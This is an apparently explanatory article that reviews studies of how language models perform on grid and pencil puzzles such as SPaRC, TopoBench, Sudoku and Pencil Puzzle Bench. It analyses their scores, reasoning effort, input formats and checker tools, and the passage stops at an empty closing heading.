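Kaesberg and colleagues tested eight open models in three settings: a single answer, one step at a time, and one step at a time with backtracking. In the third setting, a model could undo moves by going back along its line one position at a time. It still could not correct a finished line, because the run stopped when the line reached the end point.

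| Model | Single answer | Step by step | With backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.6% | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 16.2% | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.4% | 11.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.2% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| R1 Distill 32B | 3.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Magistral Small 24B | 1.6% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| *Average* | 7.6% | 7.9% | 7.7% |

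When the models moved step by step, their average score hardly changed, but the gap between them narrowed. Five weaker models gained between 1.0 and 5.4 points, while GPT-OSS lost 5.6 points and OLMo lost 4.8. These two losses are slightly larger than would be likely by chance.

The weaker models gained because the program no longer let them write invalid lines. Qwen 3 32B gained the most, doubling its score.

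On the hardest puzzles (level 5), the setting made no visible difference. The eight models together solved four puzzles when giving a single answer, four when working step by step and three when allowed to backtrack, out of about 712 attempts in each setting. One of the three successes with backtracking came from Qwen 3 0.6B, a tiny model that otherwise performs about as well as random moves, so luck may account for some of the successes.

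### Why the strongest models did worse

GPT-OSS and OLMo rarely wrote invalid lines when they answered in a single response, so a list of legal moves could not help them much. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that choosing each move separately made the models focus on the next step instead of planning the whole line.

GPT-OSS's successful run on the 2 by 2 stars puzzle shows how this could happen. Before its first move, the model worked out a complete and correct route. Before its second, it started again, recalculating the coordinates and reconsidering whether the two colours had to be in separate regions. It also tried to work out where the line had begun, which the grid no longer showed because the program marks the start with the same letter as every other visited position. It arrived at the same route, and the last three moves were forced.

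On a longer puzzle, a model that plans afresh at each step has many chances to abandon a good route. GPT-OSS took an average of 14.7 steps per puzzle. If it had a correct plan and a 2% chance of departing from it at each of 15 steps, it would complete the plan 74% of the time (0.98^15). The number of puzzles it solved fell to about 74% of the earlier figure, from 108 to 80. The calculation is only an illustration, since some moves are forced and some departures lead to another solution, but it shows that a small inconsistency is enough to explain the loss.

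The results by rule fit this explanation. GPT-OSS lost accuracy on nearly every kind of rule when it moved step by step. Its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 16.8% on puzzles with dots, from 21.4% to 14.1% on those with stones, and from 15.5% to 9.0% on those with triangles. If one rule had become harder to apply, the loss would have been more concentrated in puzzles with that rule. Accuracy could also decline across rules if the model had memorized solutions and could recall them only in the format it had seen.

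GPT-OSS solved 29 fewer puzzles when it could backtrack than when it couldn't, although backtracking should have helped it recover from bad moves. It also backtracked very little. Its median run took about 1.2 steps for each step in the final line, compared with about 2.2 for Magistral Small.

(Across all models, the ratio was about 1.66, from which Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that a third of the steps were backtracking. The true share is closer to a fifth, because each step back also cancels a step forward. If a run takes 166 steps and leaves a line of 100, 133 of the steps went forward and 33 went back.)

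Kaesberg and colleagues suspect that training rewards confident answers and discourages models from correcting themselves. But such models often correct themselves in their written reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Strong models may do most of their backtracking there, before they choose a move. That would explain why they seldom undo moves, though not why their scores fell when they had the option. Perhaps they plan less carefully when they can undo a move, but this is a guess.

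### Reaching the end and satisfying the rules

The random-move program and the shortest-path program, which uses a standard search method called A*, help separate the difficulty of drawing a line to the end point from that of satisfying the symbols. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the share of completed lines that solved the puzzle.

| Solver | Reached the end | Solved | Solved, of those that reached the end |
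|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 31% | 2.4% | 8% |
| Shortest path (A*) | 100% | 6.4% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 43% | 2.7% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85% | 16.0% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, with backtracking | 94% | 10.2% | 11% |

A* always reaches the end but fails on 468 of the 500 puzzles, so finding a way through the grid is a small part of the task. GPT-OSS reached the end less reliably than A* but solved two and a half times as many puzzles, which shows that it applied the symbols' rules to some extent. In 69% of its runs, it drew a proper line to the end but broke a symbol's rule. These runs made up more than four fifths of its failures, and the rest ended with no legal move. The format of the answer therefore can't be the main obstacle for GPT-OSS.

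The random program's 8% is surprisingly high compared with the 6% for A*. It probably reached the end mostly on small grids, where an arbitrary line is more likely to be a solution.

Backtracking let R1 Distill 32B, one of the weaker models, escape dead ends and complete a line in 88% of its runs, up from 50% without it. Only a few of the extra lines happened to solve the puzzle, so accuracy rose from just 5.2% to 6.8%. The share of completed lines that were correct fell from about 10% to 8%.

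Kaesberg and colleagues use A* to explain why backtracking raised low scores and lowered high ones. With backtracking, models drew shorter lines, which were therefore more like the shortest route that A* finds. That route solves 6.4% of the puzzles, so the change would tend to raise scores that had been below 6.4% and lower those that had been above it. The scores mostly follow this pattern, although Nemotron stayed at about 11%. A stronger test would check whether models with backtracking solved the same puzzles as A*, but Kaesberg and colleagues report no such comparison.

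### Lines that are too short

The known solutions get longer as the difficulty rises, because larger grids and more symbols require detours. Models' single answers also got longer, but by much less. When models moved step by step, their lines barely got longer with difficulty, and with backtracking the lines were even shorter. GPT-OSS averaged 19.8 steps in its single answers and 14.7 when it moved step by step.

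Models drew shorter lines when working step by step, even though they wrote up to five times as many tokens per puzzle as in a single answer. With backtracking, they wrote up to ten times as many. Token counts also rose with difficulty in step-by-step runs, but not in the single-answer setting. However, each puzzle took about 15 moves, so even with five times the tokens, a model used only about a third as many on each move as on a whole single answer. Many of those tokens were probably repetition, as in the stars puzzle, where GPT-OSS reread the grid before every move. Kaesberg and colleagues found no correlation between token count and line length.

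### Model size

The step-by-step format also changes how accuracy varies with model size. Kaesberg and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen 3, with 0.6, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the single-answer setting, accuracy rose to 12.6% at 14 billion parameters, then dropped to 5.2% at 32 billion, below that of the 4-billion version. In the step-by-step setting, it rose with every increase in size, reaching 10.6% at 32 billion. The single-answer drop therefore probably came from the 32B model's trouble writing out its answers, as Kaesberg and colleagues suggest, and not from weaker reasoning.

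Increasing model size nevertheless helped little at the top of this range. The 14B model solved 10.2% of the puzzles step by step, and the 32B model, with more than twice as many parameters, solved only two more of the 500. Long reasoning made a much larger difference. Without it, the 14B model solved 3.4% and the 32B model 2.2%, about as many as random moves. Both also reached more dead ends, although they never had more than a few directions to choose from.

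The main comparison included no closed frontier models, so it is unknown whether the strongest models of 2026 would lose accuracy in the same way. A better model might follow its plan from one move to the next. Later studies also changed the conditions by training models in Spatial-Gym or giving them a checker.

### Pictures in place of text

The main SPaRC scores come from text grids, so trouble reading pictures cannot have caused the models' failures. But people solved the puzzles from pictures, so the comparison would be unfair if models could do much better from pictures than from text.

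In 2025, Kaesberg and colleagues found that o4-mini did worse when given a screenshot of each puzzle instead of a text grid. It solved 28 puzzles (5.6%) from screenshots and 63 from text grids with no worked example, which is the closest comparison because the screenshot prompt had no example either. The difference was largest on the easier puzzles, where invalid paths were the main cause.

People drew their answers on the picture, but o4-mini had to convert what it saw into SPaRC's doubled coordinates. The text prompt gives the start and end positions as numbers, while the instructions for the picture version only describe what the start and end look like. We therefore can't tell from this test whether o4-mini misunderstood the picture or understood it but wrote down the wrong positions. The prompt also has a place for a text description of the puzzle, so the test may not have used pictures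 alone.

Models don't have to write coordinates in Spatial-Gym, but switching from text to pictures hurt performance even more there. In the April 2026 paper, Kaesberg and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-32B, a version of Qwen 3 that accepts images. It solved 10.2% of the puzzles (51) from text, almost the same as the text-only model's 10.6%, but only 2.8% (14) from pictures. Random moves solve 12. Even at level 1, its accuracy fell from about 35% with text to about 12% with pictures.

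Conflicting instructions may have contributed to Qwen3-VL's fall to 2.8%. As printed in the paper, the general instructions for the picture version assign 0 to up, 1 to right, 2 to down and 3 to left, but the message at each step assigns 0 to right, 1 to up, 2 to left and 3 to down. A model that answered with numbers from the general instructions would have moved in the wrong direction every time. Models could also answer with the name of a direction, and Kaesberg and colleagues do not report how often Qwen3-VL did so. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the model received the text grid alongside the picture. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the model could see the puzzle.

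In the group's August 2026 study, by contrast, Qwen 3.5 397B scored about ten points higher with labelled pictures than with text. Pictures can evidently help a strong model if it does not have to work out positions and symbols from the drawing alone.

Frontier models still have some trouble with pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly. Of all the models' wrong answers, 73% came from errors of visual perception. The most common of these errors, at 31% of wrong answers, was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and a SPaRC picture requires similar judgments. Miscounting objects accounted for another 23%.

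The 73% share of visual errors partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% of them include an image. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one of a small group of earlier models had got wrong, so the figure does not describe errors in everyday use. An AI model classified the errors, although a second model produced a similar share, 72%. The order of difficulty is more informative than this share. On the questions Kelly and colleagues first collected, people were most accurate on the visual ones and least accurate on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, while the order was reversed for models.

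More reasoning improved results on the visual questions only slightly. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and measured how often a model would get all four right on four attempts each. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, this rate rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. A model that misreads the position of a line or symbol can reason at length without correcting that mistake.

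## Do models fail in the same way on other grid puzzles?

Models' accuracy also falls steeply on grid puzzles unrelated to *The Witness*. *TopoBench* (March 2026) contains 900 puzzles of six kinds. The best of nine models, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, solved 71% of the easy ones and 24% of the hard ones. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of puzzle. The best, GPT-5, solved 83.8% at the easiest level and 5.7% at the hardest. It is less clear what makes a puzzle hard for a model, because most studies change several things at once between difficulty levels.

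### Loops, regions and connections

TopoBench has 50 easy, 50 medium and 50 hard puzzles of each kind. Models received the rules, one solved example and the puzzle drawn in text characters. They had one attempt at each puzzle, could write up to 100,000 tokens and could not run code. Three models, all from 2025, did far better than the rest. The table shows the percentage they solved at each level.

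| Puzzle | What the solver does | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Free | Link matching colours with lines that never cross and that fill the grid | 66 / 22 / 2 | 72 / 54 / 2 | 64 / 22 / 0 |
| Bridges | Join all islands into one network, with a set number of bridges at each | 90 / 72 / 44 | 86 / 66 / 22 | 94 / 88 / 40 |
| Loopy | Draw one closed loop along the sides of squares, using a set number of sides of each numbered square | 32 / 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 / 0 | 26 / 0 / 0 |
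| Galaxies | Divide the grid into regions that look the same after a half-turn | 58 / 0 / 0 | 16 / 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| Undead | Place monsters so that the right number are visible along lines that mirrors deflect | 88 / 80 / 52 | 78 / 10 / 0 | 76 / 46 / 10 |
| Pattern | Shade squares to match the run lengths given for each row and column | 92 / 90 / 44 | 90 / 78 / 30 | 82 / 64 / 12 |
| *All* | | 71 / 44 / 24 | 60 / 35 / 9 | 58 / 37 / 10 |

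Loopy is the closest to SPaRC. Its line also runs along the sides of squares, and its numbers work like SPaRC's triangles. GPT-5 mini solved about a third of the Loopy puzzles on 5 by 5 grids, and none of the three models solved any of the 50 on 7 by 7 grids. (With no successes in 50, the 95% interval still reaches up to 7%.)

TopoBench suggests that models find rules about the whole grid, such as the single closed loop, harder than rules they can check piece by piece. SPaRC gives this idea little support. On its single-rule sets, o4-mini did better than expected on stars and stones, which depend on whole regions, but no better than expected on dots and triangles, which a solver can check one at a time.

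Two models were tested on both SPaRC and TopoBench. OLMo 3.1 32B solved 51% of SPaRC's level 1 puzzles and Qwen 3 32B solved 20%, but each solved only 7% of TopoBench's easy puzzles. An easy TopoBench board is usually 5 by 5 squares, which would be a large grid in SPaRC.

No one tested people on TopoBench. For a human comparison, the paper uses an earlier benchmark in which a human expert solved every puzzle at the settings easiest for people. TopoBench's easy level is about as hard as those settings or easier, so the comparison covers only that level. The paper only assumes that the hard puzzles are routine for skilled people.

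### Levels named after people

Berdoz and colleagues used four levels called trivial, human easy, human normal and human hard. These are settings in the programs that generate the puzzles, and they control the grid size and the number of clues. The results include no human scores. Each model tried 105 puzzles at each level, five of each kind. The numbers in brackets are the average tokens per puzzle.

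| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% (4,154) | 69.5% (10,180) | 58.1% (17,274) | 5.7% (19,862) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% (7,695) | 53.3% (20,633) | 44.8% (27,038) | 0% (36,787) |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% (10,602) | 56.2% (29,714) | 41.0% (43,751) | 1.0% (61,307) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 69.5% (10,257) | 44.8% (19,033) | 21.0% (23,104) | 0% (23,609) |

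GPT-5 solved most of the puzzles at the first three levels, including 61 of the 105 at the third, but only 6 at the fourth. Its steepest drop therefore came on puzzles it could not have guessed. On SPaRC, by contrast, o4-mini failed half of even the easiest puzzles.

The token counts also differ from earlier results. QwQ 32B wrote slightly less on SPaRC's hardest puzzles than on its easiest, and the models in Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* wrote less once puzzles became too hard. Here, all four models wrote at least twice as much at the hardest level as at the easiest. Only Qwen's count levelled off, rising by 2% at the last step.

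Part of the increase could come from failed attempts, which tend to be longer. In TopoBench, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged about 21,800 tokens when it was right and 40,700 when it was wrong. If that ratio also held for the puzzles of Berdoz and colleagues, the rise in failures from 23% to 100% would increase DeepSeek's average by a factor of about 1.6. Its average actually grew by a factor of 4.8, so it wrote more on harder puzzles even after accounting for the extra failures. Token counts therefore don't always level off or fall when models collapse.

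### Which mistakes cause the failures?

Berdoz and colleagues also studied the structure of models' reasoning. They used language models to break the written reasoning of open models into separate claims, such as "this square is empty", and to link each claim to those it depends on. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle. The linking was imperfect. The researchers inspected 200 inferences by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct.

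They then calculated how focused the reasoning was. In their model, a quantity of "flow" starts at the claims that rest on nothing else and spreads along the links. The measure of efficiency is

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

where V is the number of claims in the reasoning, C is the smallest number of claims that states the solution, and H is the entropy of the flow, a measure of how widely it spreads. If the flow spreads evenly over all the claims, η is 0. If it is only as spread out as it would be over C claims, η is 1. For example, suppose that a solution takes 10 claims and the reasoning contains 1,000. If the flow is as spread out as it would be over 100 claims, η is 0.5.

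Efficiency was almost uncorrelated with the number of tokens (−0.05). Longer reasoning tended to contain more checking relative to the work that led to the solution. On Tents, a puzzle about placing objects on a grid, failed attempts were less than half as efficient as successful ones, and their first false claim came earlier. This comparison can't show whether early errors caused the failures or whether harder puzzles produced both.

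TopoBench tested the causes of failure directly by planting mistakes in partial solutions. GPT-5 mini first labeled the mistakes in 750 attempts by DeepSeek V3.2, 455 of which had failed. Then, on 300 Bridges puzzles and 300 Undead puzzles, DeepSeek had to finish a correct solution from roughly the first 15%, altered to include one kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Share of failed attempts with it | Bridges solved after planting it | Undead solved after planting it |
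|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.2% | 44.7% |
| Early commitment to a wrong path | 32% | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| A move that breaks a rule | 4% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Losing track of the board | 18% | 58.4% | 33.0% |
| Repeating earlier reasoning | 33% | 62.2% | 39.0% |

A wrong start lowered accuracy the most on Bridges, and only on the larger boards. Accuracy stayed above 90% at the easy level but fell from 82% to 43% at the medium level and from 32% to 8% at the hard level. DeepSeek could evidently abandon a wrong path when there was little to undo. Its failures on the larger boards resemble those of R1 70B on SPaRC, where the model often detected a missed dot but couldn't find a new route.

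Planted rule violations were also harmful, even though they were rare in DeepSeek's own reasoning. The researchers conclude that the frequency of a mistake is a poor guide to the harm it does. But a mistake must be both common and harmful to explain many failures, as early commitment is. If the labels are right, rule violations can't account for more than about 4% of failures.

The researchers regard repetition as a harmless by-product of searching, but their data don't settle whether it is harmless. The 5.7-point drop on Undead could be chance, or the true drop could be as large as about 13 points. A control that added random material of similar length lowered the score by 9 points on the same puzzles.

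The most common label was giving up, which appeared in 76% of the failed attempts. DeepSeek always wrote at least about 22,000 tokens before giving up, so it did not decline the hard puzzles outright.

### The same puzzles in another form

TopoBench also shows that some of the failures depend on how the puzzle is written. When a grid is drawn in characters, a single token can span two neighbouring squares, so two rows of equal length may take up different numbers of tokens. This makes it harder for a model to tell which squares are above one another. The researchers rewrote the puzzles as numbers separated by commas, so that the tokens lined up with the squares.

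Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy across the three levels rose from 58% to 95% on Bridges and from 5% to 37% on Galaxies, where it solved 56 of 150 puzzles. Only 50 of those 150 puzzles are easy, so Gemini must have solved at least six at the medium or hard level, where it had solved none before. DeepSeek's accuracy on Galaxies also rose, by 28 points. The earlier scores of zero on the larger Galaxies boards therefore reflect the text format as much as the difficulty of rotational symmetry.

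But the number format lowered some scores. DeepSeek lost 26 points on Undead, and GPT-5 mini lost 22 on Pattern. Adding a picture to the text helped on some puzzles and hurt on others. SPaRC writes each position as a separate entry in a list, so its standard format may already avoid some of the problems with TopoBench's character drawings. No one has run the same comparison on SPaRC.

The researchers then gave DeepSeek a program that kept track of the board on 50 hard Bridges puzzles:

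| Help available | Puzzles solved | Answers with a valid board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% |
| Making moves and viewing the board | 26% | 96% |
| Making moves and a list of the bridges each island still needs | 46% | 100% |
| All of these, plus legal moves and connections between islands | 50% | 100% |

They conclude that DeepSeek's main difficulty on Bridges is extracting the constraints from the grid, not reasoning about them. The table supports this only weakly. With only 50 puzzles, a rise from 40% to 50% could be chance. In the last row, the program supplied the constraints and every board was valid, yet DeepSeek still failed half the puzzles. Those failures must have come from choosing the wrong bridges.

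The researchers tried nine additions to the prompt, including instructions to plan or backtrack and worked examples of recovering from a mistake. None clearly improved on the basic prompt, with which DeepSeek solved 60% of 100 medium and hard Bridges puzzles. It solved 61% with the best addition and 51% with the worst, an instruction to check and correct the answer.

### Opposite results on Sudoku

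*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine tasks of increasing difficulty, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and three of Apple's four puzzles. The models did worst on Sudoku. GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking passed only the first level, and Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen Plus failed every level.

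*NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, August 2026) tests models on 15 kinds of puzzle in English and Korean, with 100 puzzles for each kind, language and level. Gemini 3 Pro had failed every level in Utsho and colleagues' tests, but in *NOLLI* the smaller Gemini 3 Flash solved 81% of the easy English Sudokus and 23% of the hard ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly 90% of the hard ones.

Neither study tested people, and three differences between them could explain the disagreement:

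- Utsho and colleagues wrote the puzzle as a string of 81 characters and required the answer in the same form. A model has to count along the string to find out which digits share a column, and TopoBench shows how much such details can matter.
- They required the whole grid, whereas Choi and colleagues asked for the digits in four to six squares. Suppose a model fills each of 40 empty squares correctly 99% of the time, independently. It would complete 67% of the grids but get four chosen squares right 96% of the time.
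- They appear to have recorded a single result, such as pass or fail, for each model at each level. One failure says little about how often a model would succeed.

The near-total failure in the April study therefore shows that models of that generation usually failed at Sudoku when they had to read and write the grid in one particular way. It is poor evidence that they couldn't solve Sudoku.

The order of the other tasks is hard to interpret because level 3 of one task may be harder than level 3 of another. GPT-5 Pro passed all six levels of a task about satisfying logical clauses. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to pass level 6 of Rubik's Cube, even though it failed the simplest Sudoku.

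### Size, clues and depth

The three difficulty levels in TopoBench keep the same rules, but most boards grow from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10 squares, which quadruples their area. The paper calls this growth modest and says the main change is in deduction depth, the length of the chain of inferences a solver needs. Four of the six kinds of puzzle have a generator setting for deduction depth, and it generally rises with board size. The drop in performance on those four could therefore come from larger boards or deeper deductions.

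Pattern's generator has no such setting, so the levels differ only in board size. GPT-5 mini solved 46 of 50 puzzles at 5 by 5, 45 at 7 by 7 and 22 at 10 by 10. A larger board is therefore enough to sharply reduce the number of puzzles solved, though it may also require longer chains of deduction.

These results also show that the number of possible arrangements is a poor guide to difficulty. Each square in Pattern is either shaded or not, so a 5 by 5 board has 2²⁵ possible arrangements, or about 34 million. A 7 by 7 board has 2⁴⁹, nearly 17 million times as many, yet GPT-5 mini solved only one puzzle fewer. Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions at every level, but all six models that Utsho and colleagues tested could solve it after short scrambles.

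Earlier work put more weight on the number of possible arrangements. Berdoz and colleagues cite *ZebraLogic* (2025), a study of logic-grid puzzles, for a "curse of complexity" in which models do worse as the constraints increase. In a typical puzzle, the solver works out who lives in which house and what each person owns, drinks and so on. With N houses and M such attributes, there are (N!)ᴹ arrangements, or 216 for three houses and three attributes and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six of each. Puzzles with more houses also have more clues to combine, so a fall in accuracy as the number of arrangements grows doesn't show that this number is the cause.

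NOLLI's Sudokus all use a 9 by 9 grid, but the number of digits already filled in falls from 41 on easy puzzles to 38 on medium and 33 on hard. Gemini 3 Flash solved 81%, 52% and 23% of the English versions at those levels.

The size of this fall is partly by design, because Choi and colleagues adjusted each kind of puzzle until Gemini 3 Flash, at medium reasoning effort, solved about 75%, 50% and 25% at the three levels. Still, a small change to the Sudokus was enough. The hard level has 48 empty squares instead of 40 and requires answers for six squares instead of four. If every square carried the same risk of error, these two changes would lower accuracy from 81% to about 68%. The rest of the fall must come from harder deductions.

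This fits the research on human Sudoku solvers, which found that puzzles are harder when fewer digits can be deduced at each stage. Other models also did worse with fewer digits, but by different amounts. With reasoning off, Qwen 3.5 9B solved about half of the easy Sudokus and about a tenth of the hard ones, a much steeper drop than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Other NOLLI puzzles also became harder without growing. These results are for Gemini 3 Flash:

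| Puzzle | What changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper, medium to hard | 14 mines to 18, on the same 9 by 9 board | 44% to 22% |
| English cipher, easy to hard | Answer shortened from 20–24 letters to 6–10, but a second layer of encryption added | 75% to 23% |
| Korean family terms, easy to hard | Chain of relations shortened from 4–5 steps to 2–3, but irrelevant remarks increased from 15 to 112 | 77% to 31% |

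Choi and colleagues found that the obvious measure of puzzle size increased from the easy level to the hard level in only 8 of their 15 kinds of puzzle. The harder levels were still harder for most other models. Across the 12 models that solved more than 3% of the puzzles overall, accuracy fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task.

Accuracy on the puzzle about family terms fell while the chain of relations became shorter, so deduction depth may not be the only cause of failure. But that puzzle is a language task with a lot of distracting text, so it is weak evidence about grids. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would keep the board at, say, 7 by 7 squares and change only the depth setting in the generators that TopoBench used.

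SPaRC's difficulty level can't settle the question either, because it counts every extra symbol as added difficulty. An extra symbol can make a SPaRC puzzle easier if it shows where the line has to go, just as an extra starting digit makes a Sudoku easier.

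## What lets a model solve the hard puzzles?

In March 2026 the best models solved about 27% of a set of 300 hard grid puzzles when they had to answer in one reply. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved 56% of a smaller set when it could test its moves along the way. By November the benchmark's leaderboard included a score of 97.6%.

In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested 51 models on 20 kinds of pencil puzzle, a family of logic puzzles that includes Sudoku. The puzzles come from puzz.link, a Japanese site where hobbyists share puzzles they have made. Of the 15 puzzles of each kind, five need few moves, five need a moderate number and five need many. Each puzzle has exactly one solution.

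These puzzles are much harder for models than SPaRC's. GPT-OSS 120B solved 21.6% of the SPaRC test puzzles but only one of these 300. Qwen 3.5 397B solved 38.0% of SPaRC's puzzles in text form but only two of these. The typical grid here has 100 squares, while SPaRC's largest has 36.

### More reasoning

Waugh gave GPT-5.2 all 300 puzzles at five levels of reasoning effort, with one attempt at each puzzle:

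| Reasoning effort | Solved | Wrong answer | No answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 299 | 0 | 0.3% |
| Low | 7 | 293 | 0 | 2.3% |
| Medium | 28 | 272 | 0 | 9.3% |
| High | 62 | 235 | 3 | 20.7% |
| Maximum | 81 | 87 | 132 | 27.0% |

Waugh describes this as an 81-fold improvement, but the baseline is a single solved puzzle. The 95% confidence interval for one success in 300 is 0.06% to 1.9%, so the true multiple could be as low as 14. The gain of 80 puzzles is a more reliable measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made almost the same gain, from 1 puzzle with long reasoning off to 82 with it on.

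A model with reasoning off has to start listing moves immediately. It can do only a fixed amount of computation before each token, and an early wrong move stays in the answer. With reasoning on, it can test a possibility and drop it before committing to a move.

The score at maximum effort probably understates GPT-5.2's ability. The model returned no answer to 132 puzzles, and Waugh counted these as unsolved. (The paper's text gives the failure rate as 35%, but 132 of 300 is 44%.) Every failed request broke off after one to four hours, most after two to three, so the likely cause is a time limit on OpenAI's servers. GPT-5.2 solved 48% of the puzzles it answered, but that figure is probably too high, because the failed requests were probably for harder puzzles.

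Increasing reasoning effort helped more than using a newer version of the model. At medium effort, GPT-5 solved 18 puzzles, GPT-5.1 solved 23 and GPT-5.2 solved 28. Raising the effort from low to high increased the number GPT-5.2 solved from 7 to 62. Vankov and colleagues found little benefit from longer reasoning, but mostly on problems that were already easy for models.

But extra effort raised the recorded cost of an attempt from $0.07 at low effort to $3.76 at maximum effort. The cost per solved puzzle rose from about $3 to $14.

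### A checker

Waugh also let models work on the puzzles interactively. A model could make one or more moves, see the resulting board, use a checker to find which rule the board broke, or clear the board and start again. If it stopped before solving the puzzle, the software prompted it to continue. A run ended when the model solved the puzzle, gave up or reached 5,000 moves.

The checker identifies the broken rule and marks the squares involved. In a shading puzzle, for example, it can report that two shaded squares are adjacent. It tests local rules like this one before rules about the whole board, such as a requirement that all shaded squares connect.

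Because running models this way is slow, 45 of them tried only 30 puzzles, all from four kinds. The three strongest tried 84 puzzles covering all 20 kinds. The table compares results on the same puzzles with and without the checker:

| Model | Puzzles | One reply | With checker | Checker runs that broke off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, maximum effort | 84 | 17 (20.2%) | 47 (56.0%) | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 84 | 24 (28.6%) | 28 (33.3%) | 33 |
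| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 30 | 0 (0%) | 9 (30.0%) | 20 |

In Waugh's summary, Claude's score with reasoning off rises from 0.3% to 30.0%, but the first figure is for all 300 puzzles and the second is for only 30 of them. Claude solved none of those 30 in one reply, so the gain is real, but the 95% interval for 9 out of 30 runs from 17% to 48%.

Technical failures affect these scores even more than the earlier scores. With reasoning off, Claude solved nine puzzles, failed one and lost the other 20 runs to errors such as timeouts. GPT-5.2 completed its runs on 55 puzzles and solved 47 of them. These success rates are high partly because the rules let a run continue until the model solved the puzzle or gave up.

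Some of GPT-5.2's gain may have come from dividing the work into shorter requests. When it answered in a single reply, it had to finish all its reasoning before the server's time limit. With the checker, it could reason for a while, make some moves and continue in a new request. Waugh did not test interactive play without the checker's messages, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the shorter requests and how much from the feedback.

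Models that solved puzzles must have used the rules, the checker's messages or both to choose what to try next, because they took too few turns to succeed by blind trial and error. If each square on a 10 by 10 board is either shaded or not, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible boards, or about 10³⁰. The longest run took 1,221 turns and the median run took 29.

Models in Spatial-Gym had no such feedback, even when they could backtrack. Waugh's setup is closer to SPaRC's human test, which allowed retries.

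### A run with 62 restarts

One recorded run shows how a weaker model can eventually succeed. Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the announcement by Waugh's company, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a LITS puzzle. In LITS, the solver must shade a group of four connected squares in each outlined region of a grid. All the shaded squares must connect across the grid without filling any 2 by 2 block, and two groups of the same shape may not touch along a side.

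These rules interact much as SPaRC's do. A piece that fits its own region can form a forbidden block with a piece in a neighboring region, and moving it to avoid the block can cut the shaded area in two.

Sonnet 4.5 used its tools 214 times and cleared the board 62 times before it found the solution. That makes 63 attempts, with an average of 2.4 other tool uses in each. A model can enter many moves at once, so in a typical attempt it probably placed a batch of pieces, ran a check and started again. The successful attempt may have built on what earlier checks had ruled out, but the counts alone aren't enough to tell.

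Sonnet 4.5 solved only this one of the 30 puzzles with long reasoning off. Its 30 runs cost an average of $12.20 each, or about $366 for one solved puzzle. GPT-5.2 at maximum effort cost about $17 per solved puzzle, although on a different set.

More reasoning can replace some trial and error. Approximate Labs compares two runs in which GPT-5.2 solved the same Light Up puzzle, where the solver places lamps to light a grid. The model needed fewer steps at maximum effort than at medium. A similar trade-off appears in *Baba Is You*, a video game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around a grid. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes frontier models that often reasoned for several minutes about one level, while others made many quick moves.

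### Which puzzles remained unsolved

In March, 49% of the 300 puzzles were not solved by any model in either setting. But most of the 300 were left out of the test with the checker, so those models could probably have solved more.

Results varied widely by puzzle type. GPT-5.2 solved all 15 Norinori puzzles, in which the solver shades pairs of squares, but only 5 of 15 Sudokus. The best result on Slitherlink, the loop-drawing puzzle that TopoBench calls Loopy, was 5 of 15. On Heyawake, where the rules limit the shaded squares and the lines of unshaded ones, the best result was 1 of 15.

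Waugh also looked for a measure that predicts which puzzles models fail. The number of moves in the solution accounted for only 9% of the variation in success rates, while the compressibility of the move list, measured with a standard program, accounted for 39%. Waugh suggests that repetitive solutions, which compress well, are easier because a model can continue a pattern, whereas other solutions need a new decision at each step.

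The evidence for this explanation is unclear. Waugh defines the compression ratio as compressed size divided by original size, so repetitive solutions have low ratios. But Waugh then says low ratios indicate solutions without repetition. The ratio also depends on the length of the list and the kind of puzzle. A prediction based on the kind of puzzle, the ratio and the grid's area accounts for 62% of the variation.

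### The scores of late 2026

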